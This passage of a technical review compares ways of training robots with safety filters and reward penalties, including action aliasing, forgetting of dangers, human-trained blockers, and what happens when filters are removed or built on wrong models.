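Without a remedy, the filter worked better in the environment than in the policy on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy failed to converge. These results agree with the prediction about aliasing. They conflict with an earlier argument by Gros and colleagues, reported by Krasowski and colleagues, that this kind of algorithm needs the filter in its gradient calculation to learn stably.

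The reward penalty clearly helped only on the drone. On the pendulum and in the building, all four penalty weights lowered the average return. The trained pendulum policy needed almost no corrections even without a penalty, so there was little to fix. In the building, a weight of 1 cut corrections per test run from 17 to zero, but the return fell from −16.1 to −23.1.

These losses are consistent with the proof in the previous section that a correction penalty need not lower the best return. The proof applies because the filter here leaves its own output unchanged, but the trained policies fell short of the best one.

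Putting the filter in the policy became competitive when a remedy was added. On every task, at least one of the two remedies matched or beat the reward penalty in the researchers' statistical tests. The comparison is somewhat generous, because they chose each method's best weight from its test results. But on the pendulum and building tasks, the penalty critic had a better average at all four weights than the environment filter did with or without a penalty.

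This improvement takes a lot of computing. Training with the filter in the policy took about 3.6 times as long on the navigation task, 5.5 to 6 times on the pendulum, 9 to 12 times on the drone and about 12 times in the building. The reward penalty added no measurable time. Most of the extra time went on calculating how the filter's output changes with its input, which Markgraf and colleagues did with a general optimisation library. A filter with a simple formula, such as the cart's speed limit, would add much less.

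The A2C results vary more. The filter's location makes no difference to this algorithm, so one column covers both arrangements that have no remedy.

| Task | No remedy | Reward penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −177.1 | −24.6 to −156.4 | −7.1 to −8.0 |
| Drone | −66.1 | −50.3 to −52.8 | −58.6 to −67.6 |
| Navigation | −19.5 | −22.0 to −56.1 | −24.8 to −40.7 |
| Building | −14.1 | −13.4 to −14.1 | omitted |

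The table omits the result for A2C with the loss in the building because the published figures are identical to those for TD3, which looks like a copying error.

On the pendulum, A2C without a remedy failed almost completely, and the filter corrected it about 170 times per run. On the navigation task, every remedy made A2C worse. The penalty was meant to reduce the filter's corrections, but with a weight of 1 or 2 it raised them from an average of 57 per test run to 100 in every run. Markgraf and colleagues point to the difficulty of balancing the task against safety when the best route passes close to obstacles, and note that A2C was already doing well there without a remedy.

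### Changing the reward or pulling the policy directly

A reward penalty and a training loss can look almost the same in a single step. If the cart's policy proposes a speed v and the filter executes 0.4 m/s, both can subtract w(v − 0.4)². With an exact critic, both would pull an unsafe proposal towards 0.4 m/s with strength 2w(v − 0.4). This pull falls to zero at 0.4 m/s, so on its own it brings the policy to that limit and not to the ideal speed of 0.3 m/s.

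The loss acts only in states where the filter is intervening. A reward penalty can also affect earlier states, because the critic's estimates include penalties from later steps, but the critic must first learn the penalty from data. If fast driving at 0.6 m from the wall tends to lead to corrections at 0.3 m, the reward penalty lowers the value of driving fast at 0.6 m, while the loss has no effect until the cart reaches the limit.

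In another single-state illustration by Markgraf and colleagues, the loss brought the policy to the edge of the safe range, while the penalty critic brought it inside. This may be due to the effect of later corrections, the network's smoothing of the bend at the limit, or both. The TD3 results follow the same pattern. With the filter inside the policy, the penalty critic had a better average than the loss on the pendulum, the drone and the building, where good actions often lie well inside the safe range. The loss did better on the navigation task, where the best action is usually at the edge.

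On the pendulum, the choice of weight also mattered less for the loss than for the reward penalty. With A2C, the average return stayed between −7.1 and −8.0 with the loss, but ranged from −24.6 to −156.4 with the reward penalty. Returns with the penalty varied widely even at the better weights, so a few failed runs may have pulled down the averages.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* applies such a loss to a simulated four-legged robot. Five neural networks estimate whether the robot will stay upright for a set number of further steps. The filter combines their estimates cautiously, and if the proposed action u₀ would lower the predicted safety too far, it executes

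u = u₀ + a(c − a·u₀)/(|a|² + σ²/λ)

Here a is the direction in which changing the action raises predicted safety fastest, c is the threshold that a·u should reach, σ is the disagreement between the five networks, and λ is a constant set to 1,000. The algorithm can compute this formula directly, without the slow optimisation that Markgraf and colleagues needed.

When the networks disagree, the filter stops slightly short of the threshold, so different proposals produce very slightly different actions. If a has length 1, σ is 0.1, and two unsafe proposals differ by 1 in the direction of a, the executed actions differ by about 0.00001. Action aliasing is still almost complete, so the policy needs some other signal to move away from the limit.

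The algorithm, a version of PPO, stores both the proposed and the executed action. It adds a loss, weighted by 0.01, equal to the squared distance between the policy's average proposal and the filtered action. It also stores safe and unsafe examples separately for training the safety critic, and takes four-fifths of each training batch from the unsafe store, so the critic keeps training on examples of falls after they have become rare.

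The robot stayed upright more often under random action errors and pushes than one trained with ordinary PPO or one with a different learned filter. Looking 25 steps (half a second) ahead gave the best balance, while 50 steps made the filter overcautious. None of the tests removed only the additional loss, so they don't show how much it contributed.

### The same optimum, but a harder search

Oh and colleagues proved that a perfect filter does not reduce performance in the limit, yet A2C performed very badly on the pendulum task when a filter was used. These results can both be true because the theorem is about the best available policy, not how long an algorithm takes to find it.

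In the pendulum experiments, A2C with the same filter averaged −177.1 without a remedy and −7.1 with the best loss weight. The filter therefore permitted a policy that scored about −7, but A2C didn't learn one without the remedy.

Oh and colleagues' convergence result requires enough exploration after filtering, and aliasing can make this condition very hard to meet. Suppose the cart's proposed speeds average 0.6 m/s, with a standard deviation of 0.1. About 2% of them fall below 0.4 m/s, so the algorithm soon collects evidence that slower driving earns more reward. If the average is 1.0 m/s, only about one proposal in a billion falls below 0.4 m/s. At ten steps per second, the cart would have to drive for about three years to try one.

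More randomness shortens the wait. With an average of 1.0 m/s and a standard deviation of 0.3, about 2% of proposals again fall below the limit. SAC rewards the policy for keeping its actions random, and where the critic's curve is flat, nothing counteracts that reward, so the proposals spread out. This may be one reason the simulated cars that Oh and colleagues trained with SAC learned well with a filter and no correction penalty.

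## Whether a robot that is kept from failing learns what is dangerous

A robot that trains behind a reliable filter never crashes, so it has no record of how bad a crash is. A penalised robot learns from real accidents, but it can lose this advantage. Once it avoids accidents, it stops collecting records of them, and its neural network can lose what it learned from the old ones.

### How a network forgets a danger

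Suppose the cart trains with a violation penalty and no filter, and its replay buffer keeps the latest 100,000 steps. The cart hits the wall 200 times in its first 20,000 steps and then learns to slow down. At step 100,000, crashes make up 0.2% of the buffer, which averages about one crash in every two training batches of 256 steps. By step 120,000, after less than three and a half hours of driving, the buffer no longer holds any of them.

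The critic uses the same network weights to produce its estimates for every state, so each update for one state slightly shifts the others. If driving fast brings higher reward in the middle of the room, training on those steps can also raise the estimate for driving fast near the wall, with no crash records to lower it again. Eventually the estimate for 1.0 m/s near the wall exceeds the estimate for slowing down, the policy proposes 1.0 m/s, and the cart crashes. The new crashes lower the estimate, and the cycle can start again.

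A buffer that never discards anything only slows this process. After 10 million steps, about one batch in 200 would contain any of the 200 crashes. An on-policy algorithm such as PPO is more vulnerable because it trains only on fresh data, which contains no crashes once they stop. Tabular Q-learning avoids the problem because it changes an entry only when the robot tries that action again.

### A separate memory for danger

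*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) demonstrates this forgetting with a simple game. A player stands on a hill at a position between 0 and 1 and moves 0.01 left or right each turn, with some random slip. The reward equals the position, but the player falls off beyond 1. A DQN learner soon found a good policy, but with more training it ended up always moving right and kept falling.

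Their remedy was a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the algorithm puts the last k states into a danger buffer, which it never empties, and the earlier states of that run into a safe buffer. Half of every training batch for F comes from each. The DQN then learns towards the target

r + max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − λF(s′)

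where Q is the critic's estimate, s′ and a′ are the next state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The main network may forget the falls, but the fear model keeps penalising the states that led to them.

On the hill, every learner with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. The fear model also raised the score on three Atari video games, but on Seaquest the player lost lives about as often as before.

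The number of steps k mattered a great deal. When Lipton and colleagues first tried a small k on the task of balancing a pole on a cart, some learners survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model reacted only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole, so they raised k to 20. They saw no improvement from showing the ordinary DQN its catastrophes more often without a fear model. They give no figures for that test, but it suggests that a robot needs to remember the states from which it could still have escaped, not just the crash.

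Lipton and colleagues also prove that a perfect fear model lowers the best average reward by at most λε, where ε is the share of time the best policy spends in danger states and rewards lie between 0 and 1. If that share is 1%, the reduction is at most 0.005 per step with the λ of 0.5 they used for Atari, but could be as much as 0.4 with the λ of 40 they used on the hill. The guarantee is therefore weak for tasks whose best route runs close to danger.

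### A human who blocks catastrophes

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested whether blocking could succeed where penalties fail. They defined one catastrophe in each of three Atari games: moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner.

For the first four and a half hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the learner proposed a catastrophic action, the person substituted a safe one, and the learner received a penalty. The researchers then trained a classifier, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions, and set it to block too much rather than too little. The Blocker replaced the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed. For comparison, other learners had the same human oversight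 at first, but were afterwards penalised without being blocked.

Learners without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Learners with the Blocker and penalties caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still played well. In Road Runner they still died, but the rate fell from one death every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

The learners with penalties alone had far fewer catastrophes than those without oversight, but they never stopped having them. In Pong and Road Runner, this can't be explained by the penalty being too small, because it exceeded the highest return the learner could earn in a game. In Space Invaders, the algorithm limited every reward to 1 or −1, so the comparison in that game is less fair to penalties.

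### Forgetting behind a filter

Saunders and colleagues wanted to find out why the catastrophes continued, so they counted how often the blocked Pong learner attempted a catastrophic action. They varied whether it was still learning and whether it chose its actions partly at random.

| Learner | Attempted catastrophes per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, partly random actions | 0.012 |
| Still learning, no randomness | 0.079 |
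| Learning switched off, partly random actions | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off, no randomness | 0 |

Random exploration can't be the main cause of the dangerous attempts, because removing it while the learner was still training made the problem worse. Switching off learning reduced the attempts, which suggests that the learner was forgetting what is dangerous. Even after an ordinary learner had mastered Pong, its probability of choosing a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. Switching off learning therefore helps only if the designer does it when that probability is low.

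The learner in this test had both a filter and a penalty, and it still forgot the danger. Near-misses fade from recent data in the same way as crashes. About once in 80 games it attempted a catastrophe, and the filter blocked the action while the penalty reminded it of the danger, so no harm was done. A learner with penalties alone has to cause the catastrophe to get the same reminder.

### Where the Blocker failed

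In Road Runner, dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level, where it can earn more points than on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented this until, after 16 million frames, the learner discovered that it could run along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the coyote. The Blocker did not classify this unusual position as dangerous, and the death rate rose almost to the level without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

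The Pong Blocker was more robust. It stopped every attempt to enter the forbidden zone by several other learners, including one that the researchers had trained to seek it out. But that zone is a simple strip of the screen, and the paddle can always turn back at the last moment. Saunders and colleagues chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid that late, which excludes the cart because its brakes are weak.

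Their method also becomes slower as the learner improves. The Pong Blocker needed 120 examples of attempted catastrophes. At first one frame in 166 contained an attempt, and the person took 0.8 seconds per frame, so labelling took about four and a half hours. Once the learner had improved, only about one frame in 100,000 contained an attempt, and collecting 120 examples would have taken 110 days.

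In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) shortened the labelling work by starting some simulated runs near an obstacle and withholding the penalty for hitting it, so that the robot kept heading for it. Labelling took about three hours for their simpler tasks and five for a four-legged robot. Such runs are easy to arrange in simulation, but on a physical robot they would risk accidents, or at least require a person to stop every one.

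### Keeping old failures in the training data

Xu and colleagues also kept safe and unsafe experience in separate buffers. An adapted version of the method from *Trial without Error* that used these buffers had far fewer catastrophes than an unfiltered learner, even on tasks where it often blocked actions too late. Xu and colleagues credit the buffers, but the adapted method also had a filter and a penalty, so the comparison can't isolate the buffers' effect.

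*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* also uses a separate unsafe buffer, and its quadruped safety critic gives less weight to unsafe steps further from the fall. Here too, there was no test without the buffer.

Over-sampling failures makes a classifier overestimate risk. Suppose 1% of a robot's steps are dangerous, but half of each training batch comes from the danger buffer. A classifier trained on these batches will estimate a 50% risk for a state whose true risk is 1%. If 80% of the batch is dangerous, the estimate rises to 80%. The designer has to correct for this or accept a more cautious robot.

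Replaying old experience is also harder with on-policy algorithms, which are designed to train on data from the current policy. *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) compared several methods on tasks that changed over time. CPO and two methods with adjustable multipliers had lower safety costs than ordinary PPO but forgot more than methods designed to preserve earlier learning. Adding replay to PPO reduced forgetting but gave the lowest final reward and higher safety costs than the safety methods. A combined method, which penalised unsafe behaviour and limited changes to important network weights, had the lowest safety cost and little forgetting but lost some reward.

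A robot can forget some dangers and still be overly cautious about others. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (2025) argues that severe penalties early in training can have a lasting influence on a policy, leaving it too cautious to explore.

### Failures that happen only in a model

In a simulator, failures need never become rare, because the designer can start as many runs as necessary just before an accident. Oh and colleagues trained the safety policies behind their learned filters in simulation, so a robot trained behind such a filter benefits from a different policy's earlier failures. The method depends on the quality of the simulator, though, and Saunders and colleagues doubt that anyone can simulate people accurately enough for many of the tasks where safety matters most.

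Dyna-SAuR, the algorithm in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learns a simulator from the robot's experience. Seven neural networks predict the next state, and where they disagree too much, the algorithm treats the prediction as a failure. It trains the filter entirely in simulated runs, with a reward of 1 for each step that stays within the safe and predictable region and a penalty of 100 for leaving it. The robot then explores the real task with the filter on and collects data that improve the predictions. As the predictable region grows, the next filter can allow more actions.

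The algorithm deliberately revisits imagined failures by starting some imagined runs shortly before them. On a cart-and-pole task, 30% of imagined runs start 10 to 50 steps before an earlier failure, and on a simulated two-legged walker, 45% start 20 to 100 steps before one. These step ranges are a rough guess at how late the robot can still avoid failing, and serve the same purpose as Lipton and colleagues' choice of k. Most of the other runs start from states in successful runs, where an over-strict filter would harm performance most.

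In ten training runs per task, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than three other methods, including PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. On the cart-and-pole task, none of its runs had more than one failure. When the researchers started all the imagined runs from ordinary starting states, failures increased on both tasks. This is stronger evidence that revisiting failures helps than the buffer comparisons are, although the change also removed the extra starts from successful runs.

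The failure count leaves out the data that trained the first model. Dyna-SAuR began with 30,000 steps of experience on the cart-and-pole task and 4 million on the walker, all collected without safety constraints. The designer also specified exactly what counts as a failure, such as the pole leaning more than about 24 degrees, so the model had to predict only how the robot would move and did not have to learn that falling is bad.

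In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) relied on people to judge what was dangerous. Their simulated agent had to collect apples in an arena without falling off the edge. Contractors first spent 160 hours carefully exploring the arena, and a network learned from their recordings to predict what the agent would see next. Contractors then spent only ten more hours watching clips generated by the network and drawing a curve for each to rate how good or bad every moment was, with negative values near the edge.

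The agent planned its actions with these two models and ate two of the three apples on average. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary reinforcement learning, and nearly all of them were the contractors' mistakes. Rahtz and colleagues then removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process with new clips and curves. The agent's safety did not change significantly. It could learn to avoid the edge without any recorded falls because people who knew about the drop had marked approaching it as bad.

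### What a blocked proposal leaves out

A blocked proposal contains less information than those marked clips. When the cart's filter reduces 1.0 m/s to 0.4 m/s, the correction shows the learner that 1.0 m/s is over the limit, but not whether a wall, a cushion or a person is beyond that limit, or whether the filter was right to intervene.

Xu and colleagues tried blocking unsafe actions, without any penalty, on a task where a puck had to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle. A puck that ignored the obstacle would score about 50 on average. The blocked learners scored higher, but their results varied widely and they did not learn the best policy. The researchers think the learners found out what they did about the obstacle because the filter that blocked unsafe actions occasionally made mistakes and let the puck hit it.

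A designer who has a model can also record what a blocked action would have done. The table shows these outcomes for the cart when it is 0.2 m from the wall, assuming it drives at the proposed speed for one step and then brakes fully.

| Proposed speed | Squared correction | Predicted outcome without the filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.01 | Stops 2.5 cm from the wall |
| 0.6 m/s | 0.04 | Hits the wall at 0.28 m/s |
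| 1.0 m/s | 0.36 | Hits the wall at 0.89 m/s |

The squared correction penalises all three proposals, including the harmless one. The predicted outcome distinguishes them, so a designer could base the penalty on the predicted speed of impact instead. The cart can learn to predict that speed without crashing, by measuring its brakes during hard stops in the middle of an empty room. It can't learn from those stops how much damage a collision at 0.89 m/s would do, so someone has to supply that information.

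Xu and colleagues use a filter that predicts several steps of the current policy and intervenes if the classifier labels any predicted state catastrophic. One version of the puck needs about 13 steps to stop from full speed. With that puck, a filter that checked only the current step often intervened too late, while one that checked the predicted steps prevented almost every collision. They also penalise the robot according to how dangerous its current state looks, so close calls are penalised even when the filter does not intervene.

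### When near-misses are enough

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) studied the closely related problem of how much an algorithm can infer about danger from watching only safe behaviour. They proved that it can identify the states from which failure is inevitable, but not the failure itself. A driver who avoids every tree must also avoid every state from which hitting a tree is certain. The rule "avoid trees" and the rule "avoid those states" produce the same driving, so an algorithm cannot tell which one the driver is following, however much safe driving it watches.

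The test used two simulated cars that had to avoid a round obstacle. For a car that could turn and change speed quickly, the inferred danger zone closely matched the obstacle. For a more sluggish car, the zone was considerably larger, although the obstacle was the same size.

A robot that learns from a permissive filter's corrections can likewise learn the edge of the safe set. For avoiding accidents, this is more useful than knowing where the wall is, because the edge already accounts for braking. If the filter is stricter than necessary, the robot learns the filter's limit instead. Knowing either limit is enough to keep the robot safe as long as the limit is correct and the robot and its surroundings stay the same.

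The lesson does not transfer well to a different machine. Qadri and colleagues show that a danger zone learned from a sluggish robot makes an agile one too cautious. If the cart gets brakes that are twice as strong, it can stop from 1.0 m/s in 0.25 m, but the old limit still makes it brake 0.5 m from the wall. If its brakes wear down to half their strength, it needs 1 m to stop, so a cart that starts braking at the old limit hits the wall at about 0.7 m/s. A robot could work out a new limit if it knows where the wall is and can measure its brakes, but one that knows only the old limit would need a new filter to learn from.

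Near-misses are also not enough when the robot has to choose between two dangers. If it must either scrape a bumper or break a leg, and it has received equal corrections for both, it has no reason to prefer scraping the bumper. A robot that has always stayed inside the limit has never practised recovering, either. If a shove pushes it close to a fall, it needs a response that it, or a separate fallback policy, has learned from failures, even if only in simulation.

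## What happens when the filter is removed or makes mistakes

A robot may have to work without the filter it trained with, because its computer is too slow to run the filter or an engineer switches it off. The robot's behaviour hardly changes if its policy has learned to propose safe actions, but if the policy relies on the filter's corrections, its unsafe proposals now reach the motors. Researchers can tell which has happened by testing the trained policy with and without the filter.

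### Four policies on a navigation task

Yang and colleagues ran this test on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or a wall. The start, goal and obstacles changed at random between runs. The policy chose the robot's velocity, and the robot adopted it immediately. They trained four policies, one with both a filter and their barrier-based penalty, one with only the filter, one with only the penalty, and one with neither. The table shows how often each policy reached the goal in 1,000 random environments.

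| Training | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The two policies trained with the filter performed almost identically while it was on. When it was turned off, the one trained without a penalty failed in 61% of runs, more often than the policy trained with no safety measure. This is probably because the policy with no safety measure lost reward for its collisions during training, while the filter kept the other policy from ever receiving that deduction.

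Nearly all the safety that remained after the filter was removed came from the penalty. Adding the filter to the penalty raised the success rate from 91.9% to 92.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The filter helped mainly during training, when it prevented collisions and made the policy learn faster.

The filter may also have made the policy more robust. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a random error in the robot's velocity, with a standard deviation of 20% of its top speed. Without a filter at deployment, the policy trained with both the filter and the penalty fell to 91.7%, while the policy trained with only the penalty fell to 87.6%. This gap is too large to come from the choice of test environments, but they give a single figure for each method, so luck in training may explain part of the gap.

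Removing the filter still raised the failure rate of the policy trained with both measures from 1.0% to 7.3% in the original test. On this evidence, a robot that can run the filter reliably should keep using it.

### A humanoid without a filter

Yang and colleagues then trained a Unitree G1 humanoid in simulation with both measures and ran it without a filter. In one trial, an operator's commands would have sent the robot into obstacles. The robot located them with a camera, changed its speed and direction, and avoided them.

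For climbing stairs, the barrier was the distance between the swinging foot and the next riser. The robot could not see the stairs and had to judge their height and depth from its own movement. It climbed steps about 14 cm high indoors and outdoors, and 30 cm steps indoors. With a policy trained without the barrier-based measures, the robot caught its feet on the 30 cm steps and stumbled.

These trials show that the robot can manage without a filter, but not how often it would fail, because the researchers give no success rates. The stair trials can't separate the effects of the filter and the penalty either, because the comparison policy had neither.

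### A drone whose path leaves the permitted area

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues gave their simulated drone a harder safety problem. The permitted area was 5% smaller than the figure-of-eight path, so a drone that followed the path perfectly would leave the area. The drone also had limits on its speed, tilt and rate of turn.

Researchers tested three changes to ordinary PPO training: filtering actions, penalising corrections, and starting runs only in states from which the filter could find a safe plan. They trained every combination five times and tested each policy from 100 starting states with the filter on. Filtering cut violations during training to almost zero, and safe starts made learning much faster. Penalising corrections increased the return and made the commands smoother. All three changes together gave the highest return and the fewest violations in training.

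The filter made each training step about five times slower. Learners with filtering and safe starts needed 40% as many steps to pass a return of 200, so in simulation they took roughly twice as much computing time. Needing fewer steps would be more useful on a physical drone, where flight time matters more.

The researchers then varied the size of the penalties. In the table below, the filter-trained policies also had safe starts. The highest possible return is 250. The last column measures how sharply the commands changed with the filter on, so a lower number means less chattering.

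| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps in violation | Change in commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 | 82.8% | 16.4 |
| Violation penalty 0.01 | 208.3 | 229.0 | 78.0% | 10.0 |
| Violation penalty 0.1 | 210.3 | 222.2 | 67.0% | 4.7 |
| Violation penalty 1 | 199.1 | 206.8 | 74.5% | 3.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 | 0.23% | 9.4 |
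| Filter, correction weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 | 0.22% | 7.5 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 | 0.22% | 3.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 | 0.22% | 3.0 |

At a correction weight of 0.1, the drone flew well with the filter but hardly followed the path without it. At a weight of 10, removing the filter left the average return unchanged but raised the standard deviation from 14 to 50, so some flights must have gone much worse. At a weight of 100, the unfiltered flights were more consistent, with a standard deviation of 19, but the return was about 4% lower than at a weight of 10.

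The return measures only the drone's distance from the path, so a high return without the filter doesn't mean that the drone was safe. The policies trained without a filter got higher returns when it was off because they could then fly the parts of the path outside the limits. Every policy violated constraints when the filter was off, and none did when it was on. Higher penalties led to fewer violations without the filter.

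With the filter on, the best filter-trained policy earned 2% more reward than the best policy trained with a violation penalty, a small difference compared with the variation between flights. But the penalty-only policies broke the limits in at least two-thirds of their training steps. Raising the penalty above 1 did not solve this, because training then failed to converge. Ending runs at a violation also prevented convergence, and CPO did not learn the task.

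### Flights on a real Crazyflie

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also trained policies in a more realistic simulator and flew each one five times on a Crazyflie 2.0, a small quadrotor, with the filter on. The highest possible return was 375.

The policy trained with neither the filter nor a violation penalty had an average return of 263.5, and the one trained with a violation penalty of 1 averaged 311.7. The three policies trained with the filter averaged 314.2, 316.1 and 305.5, with correction weights of 0.1, 1 and 10. Training with the filter improved the return by up to 20% over ordinary training, but by little over training with a violation penalty. The violation penalty also gave the smoothest flights. All the policies were tested with a filter, so these results provide no evidence about removing it.

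### Why the two groups give opposite advice

Yang and colleagues remove the filter after training and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues keep it, but their results differ less than their advice. In both studies, a policy trained with a filter and little or no penalty failed badly without the filter, while one trained with a large penalty still did most of its task.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the size of the penalty. Yang and colleagues use a penalty that can easily exceed the reward for progress. The drone came to depend heavily on the filter only at correction weights of 0.1 and 1.

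The tasks also differ. A robot crossing a room can usually go round an obstacle and lose little reward, so a safe policy also performs well. The drone can earn more reward on every lap by exceeding its limits, so without a filter even a well-trained policy may leave too small a safety margin.

The researchers also use different standards of safety. Yang and colleagues accept a navigation policy that completes 92.7% of its runs. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues want no violations at all, not even brief breaches of a speed or tilt limit that damage nothing, and the navigation policy would also fail by that standard.

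Finally, the drone had an accurate model and, in the real flights, a motion-capture system to measure its position. A humanoid that relies on its own noisy sensors may not have an equally reliable filter. If its designers have to remove the filter, the evidence favours training with a substantial penalty, but it doesn't show that the resulting robot is safe enough to work near people.

### Earlier signs of dependence

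*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) studied a similar problem in a strategy game. The player had to choose a unit on a map and order it to harvest resources, but most squares contained no unit the player could command. An action mask set the probability of choosing those squares almost to zero. During training, the mask also kept the algorithm from changing the network's scores for those squares, so the network was not trained to avoid them.

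With the mask, the learner earned the full return of 40 on every map size. When the researchers removed the mask after training, the return fell to 33.5 on the smallest map and about 17 on the two largest. On the second-largest map, the learner without the mask chose an invalid square about 165 times in a game of at most 200 steps.

A small penalty for invalid actions worked on the smallest map, but none of the penalties produced a return above 1 on the larger maps. There, the agents mostly avoided invalid actions but did not learn to harvest. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) offers an explanation. When an algorithm lowers the probability of an action in states where it is invalid, shared network weights can also lower it in unvisited states where the action would be valid.

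Huang and Ontañón concluded that a policy trained with a mask remains useful without it. That conclusion is reasonable for a game that ignores invalid actions, but a robot would carry them out.

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tested dependence on the filter at a much larger scale, training 880 policies on a pendulum and on simulated spacecraft docking. Like the cart, the spacecraft had a speed limit that fell as it approached its target. The table shows docking success for PPO with filters that hand control to a fallback controller, averaged over ten policies per method.

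| Task and filter | No penalty, filter on | No penalty, filter off | Correction penalty, filter on | Correction penalty, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D, simulates the fallback | 92% | 34% | 73% | 46% |
| 3D, simulates the fallback | 50% | 44% | 89% | 92% |
| 2D, checks a fixed safe region | 85% | 83% | 88% | 89% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that learners sometimes come to depend on the filter, partly by chance, and do so less often when the reward penalises corrections. The pendulum policies usually did not depend on it. One exception was a PPO learner that stored the executed action instead of the one it had proposed, and its return fell from 851 to 307 without the filter.

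A policy can also dock successfully while behaving unsafely. In the last row of the table, the policy trained without a penalty docked almost as often with the filter off, but it broke the safety limits in about 155 of its 230 steps. Policies trained with either a correction penalty or a violation penalty and no filter broke them about once per run. The researchers judged the second method the best choice if accidents during training are acceptable.

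### Several robots and no filter

Designers have another reason to remove the filter when robots work in teams. The number of possible collisions grows roughly with the square of the team's size, and a central filter needs the position and proposed action of every robot. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026), filtering took 16.9 milliseconds per decision for twenty robots, a third of the time available.

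In the hardest training scene, three simulated robots crossed paths among four obstacles. The robots controlled their acceleration, so they could not stop instantly. A policy trained with SAC and a filter but no penalty collided in 98.3% of runs after the researchers removed the filter.

Gadipudi and colleagues also tested the penalty that Yang and colleagues use. Without the filter, at most 0.3% of runs ended in a collision when a single robot controlled its velocity directly, but between 23% and 67% did when three robots controlled their acceleration. With four obstacles, few of these three robots reached their goals even with the filter on. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that every route through a crowd approaches something, so the penalty discourages them all. They used SAC, whereas Yang and colleagues used PPO, and they were proposing a competing method, so a better-tuned version of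 the penalty might do better.

One method trains the policy to copy the filter in dangerous states that the robots never visit. At each update, the algorithm generates artificial states in which robots are about to collide, computes the filter's response, and adjusts the policy towards it. The policy also learns from the actions the robots execute in ordinary experience.

When each robot sensed only its surroundings, the trained policies had no collisions in 1,800 runs without a filter. If the runs were independent, the true average rate could still be as high as about 0.17%. Training the policies to copy the filter in artificial states was essential, as the method had collisions in 8% of runs in the hardest scene without it. With sixteen robots instead of three, policies trained without this copying had collisions in every run, compared with 7% of runs for the full method.

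Gadipudi and colleagues also prove that small copying errors need not add up. Suppose a robot adopts its commanded speed at once, and the policy exceeds the barrier rule's limit by at most ν. With time steps of length Δt, the barrier value h satisfies

h_next ≥ (1 − αΔt)h − νΔt

If h falls to −ν/α, the two terms on the right balance and h can't fall any further. With the cart's α of 2 per second and a policy that exceeds the speed limit by at most 0.1 m/s, h can fall at most 5 cm below zero. Calculating the limit from a line 5 cm in front of the wall would therefore prevent a collision. For robots that control their acceleration, the corresponding bound is looser and allowing for it can use up most of the safety margin, so the researchers rely on tests.

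Teams of three and five Crazyflie drones also flew without a filter. In 17 of 18 flights, every drone reached its goal without touching anything. A motion-capture system supplied the positions, so the flights did not test the policies with the drones' own sensors.

### Adding a filter to a finished policy

A policy can also fail if it is trained without a filter and then deployed with one. *FAITH* tested this on a simulated car that had to drive in a circle without leaving a permitted area. A policy trained with the filter earned a return of 19.2 and was safe in 100% of runs, while one that used the filter only at deployment earned 9.0 and was safe in 98.4%.

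*From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025) found a similar problem in robots that learn by copying demonstrations. A barrier-based filter often pushed the robot into positions that its training had not covered, and the policy had difficulty recovering. The paper's own filter slows the robot along its intended path instead of pushing it aside. In simulation, its success rate was 51% higher than that of the barrier-based filter.

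### Filters built on a wrong model

A filter can also fail while it is running. *FAITH* shows this with a simulated vehicle much like the cart, whose acceleration and braking are limited to 1 m/s². The researchers trained a policy through a filter that capped speed at α times the distance to the boundary and ignored the limit on braking. The vehicle stayed safe in 99.95% of runs that began in the safe set when α was 0.5, but in none when α was 3.

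As with the cart, the required deceleration is α times the speed. With α = 3, the brakes are strong enough only below about 0.33 m/s, but with α = 0.5 they are strong enough up to 2 m/s. A designer who doesn't know how weak the brakes are could choose either value and believe the filter is safe.

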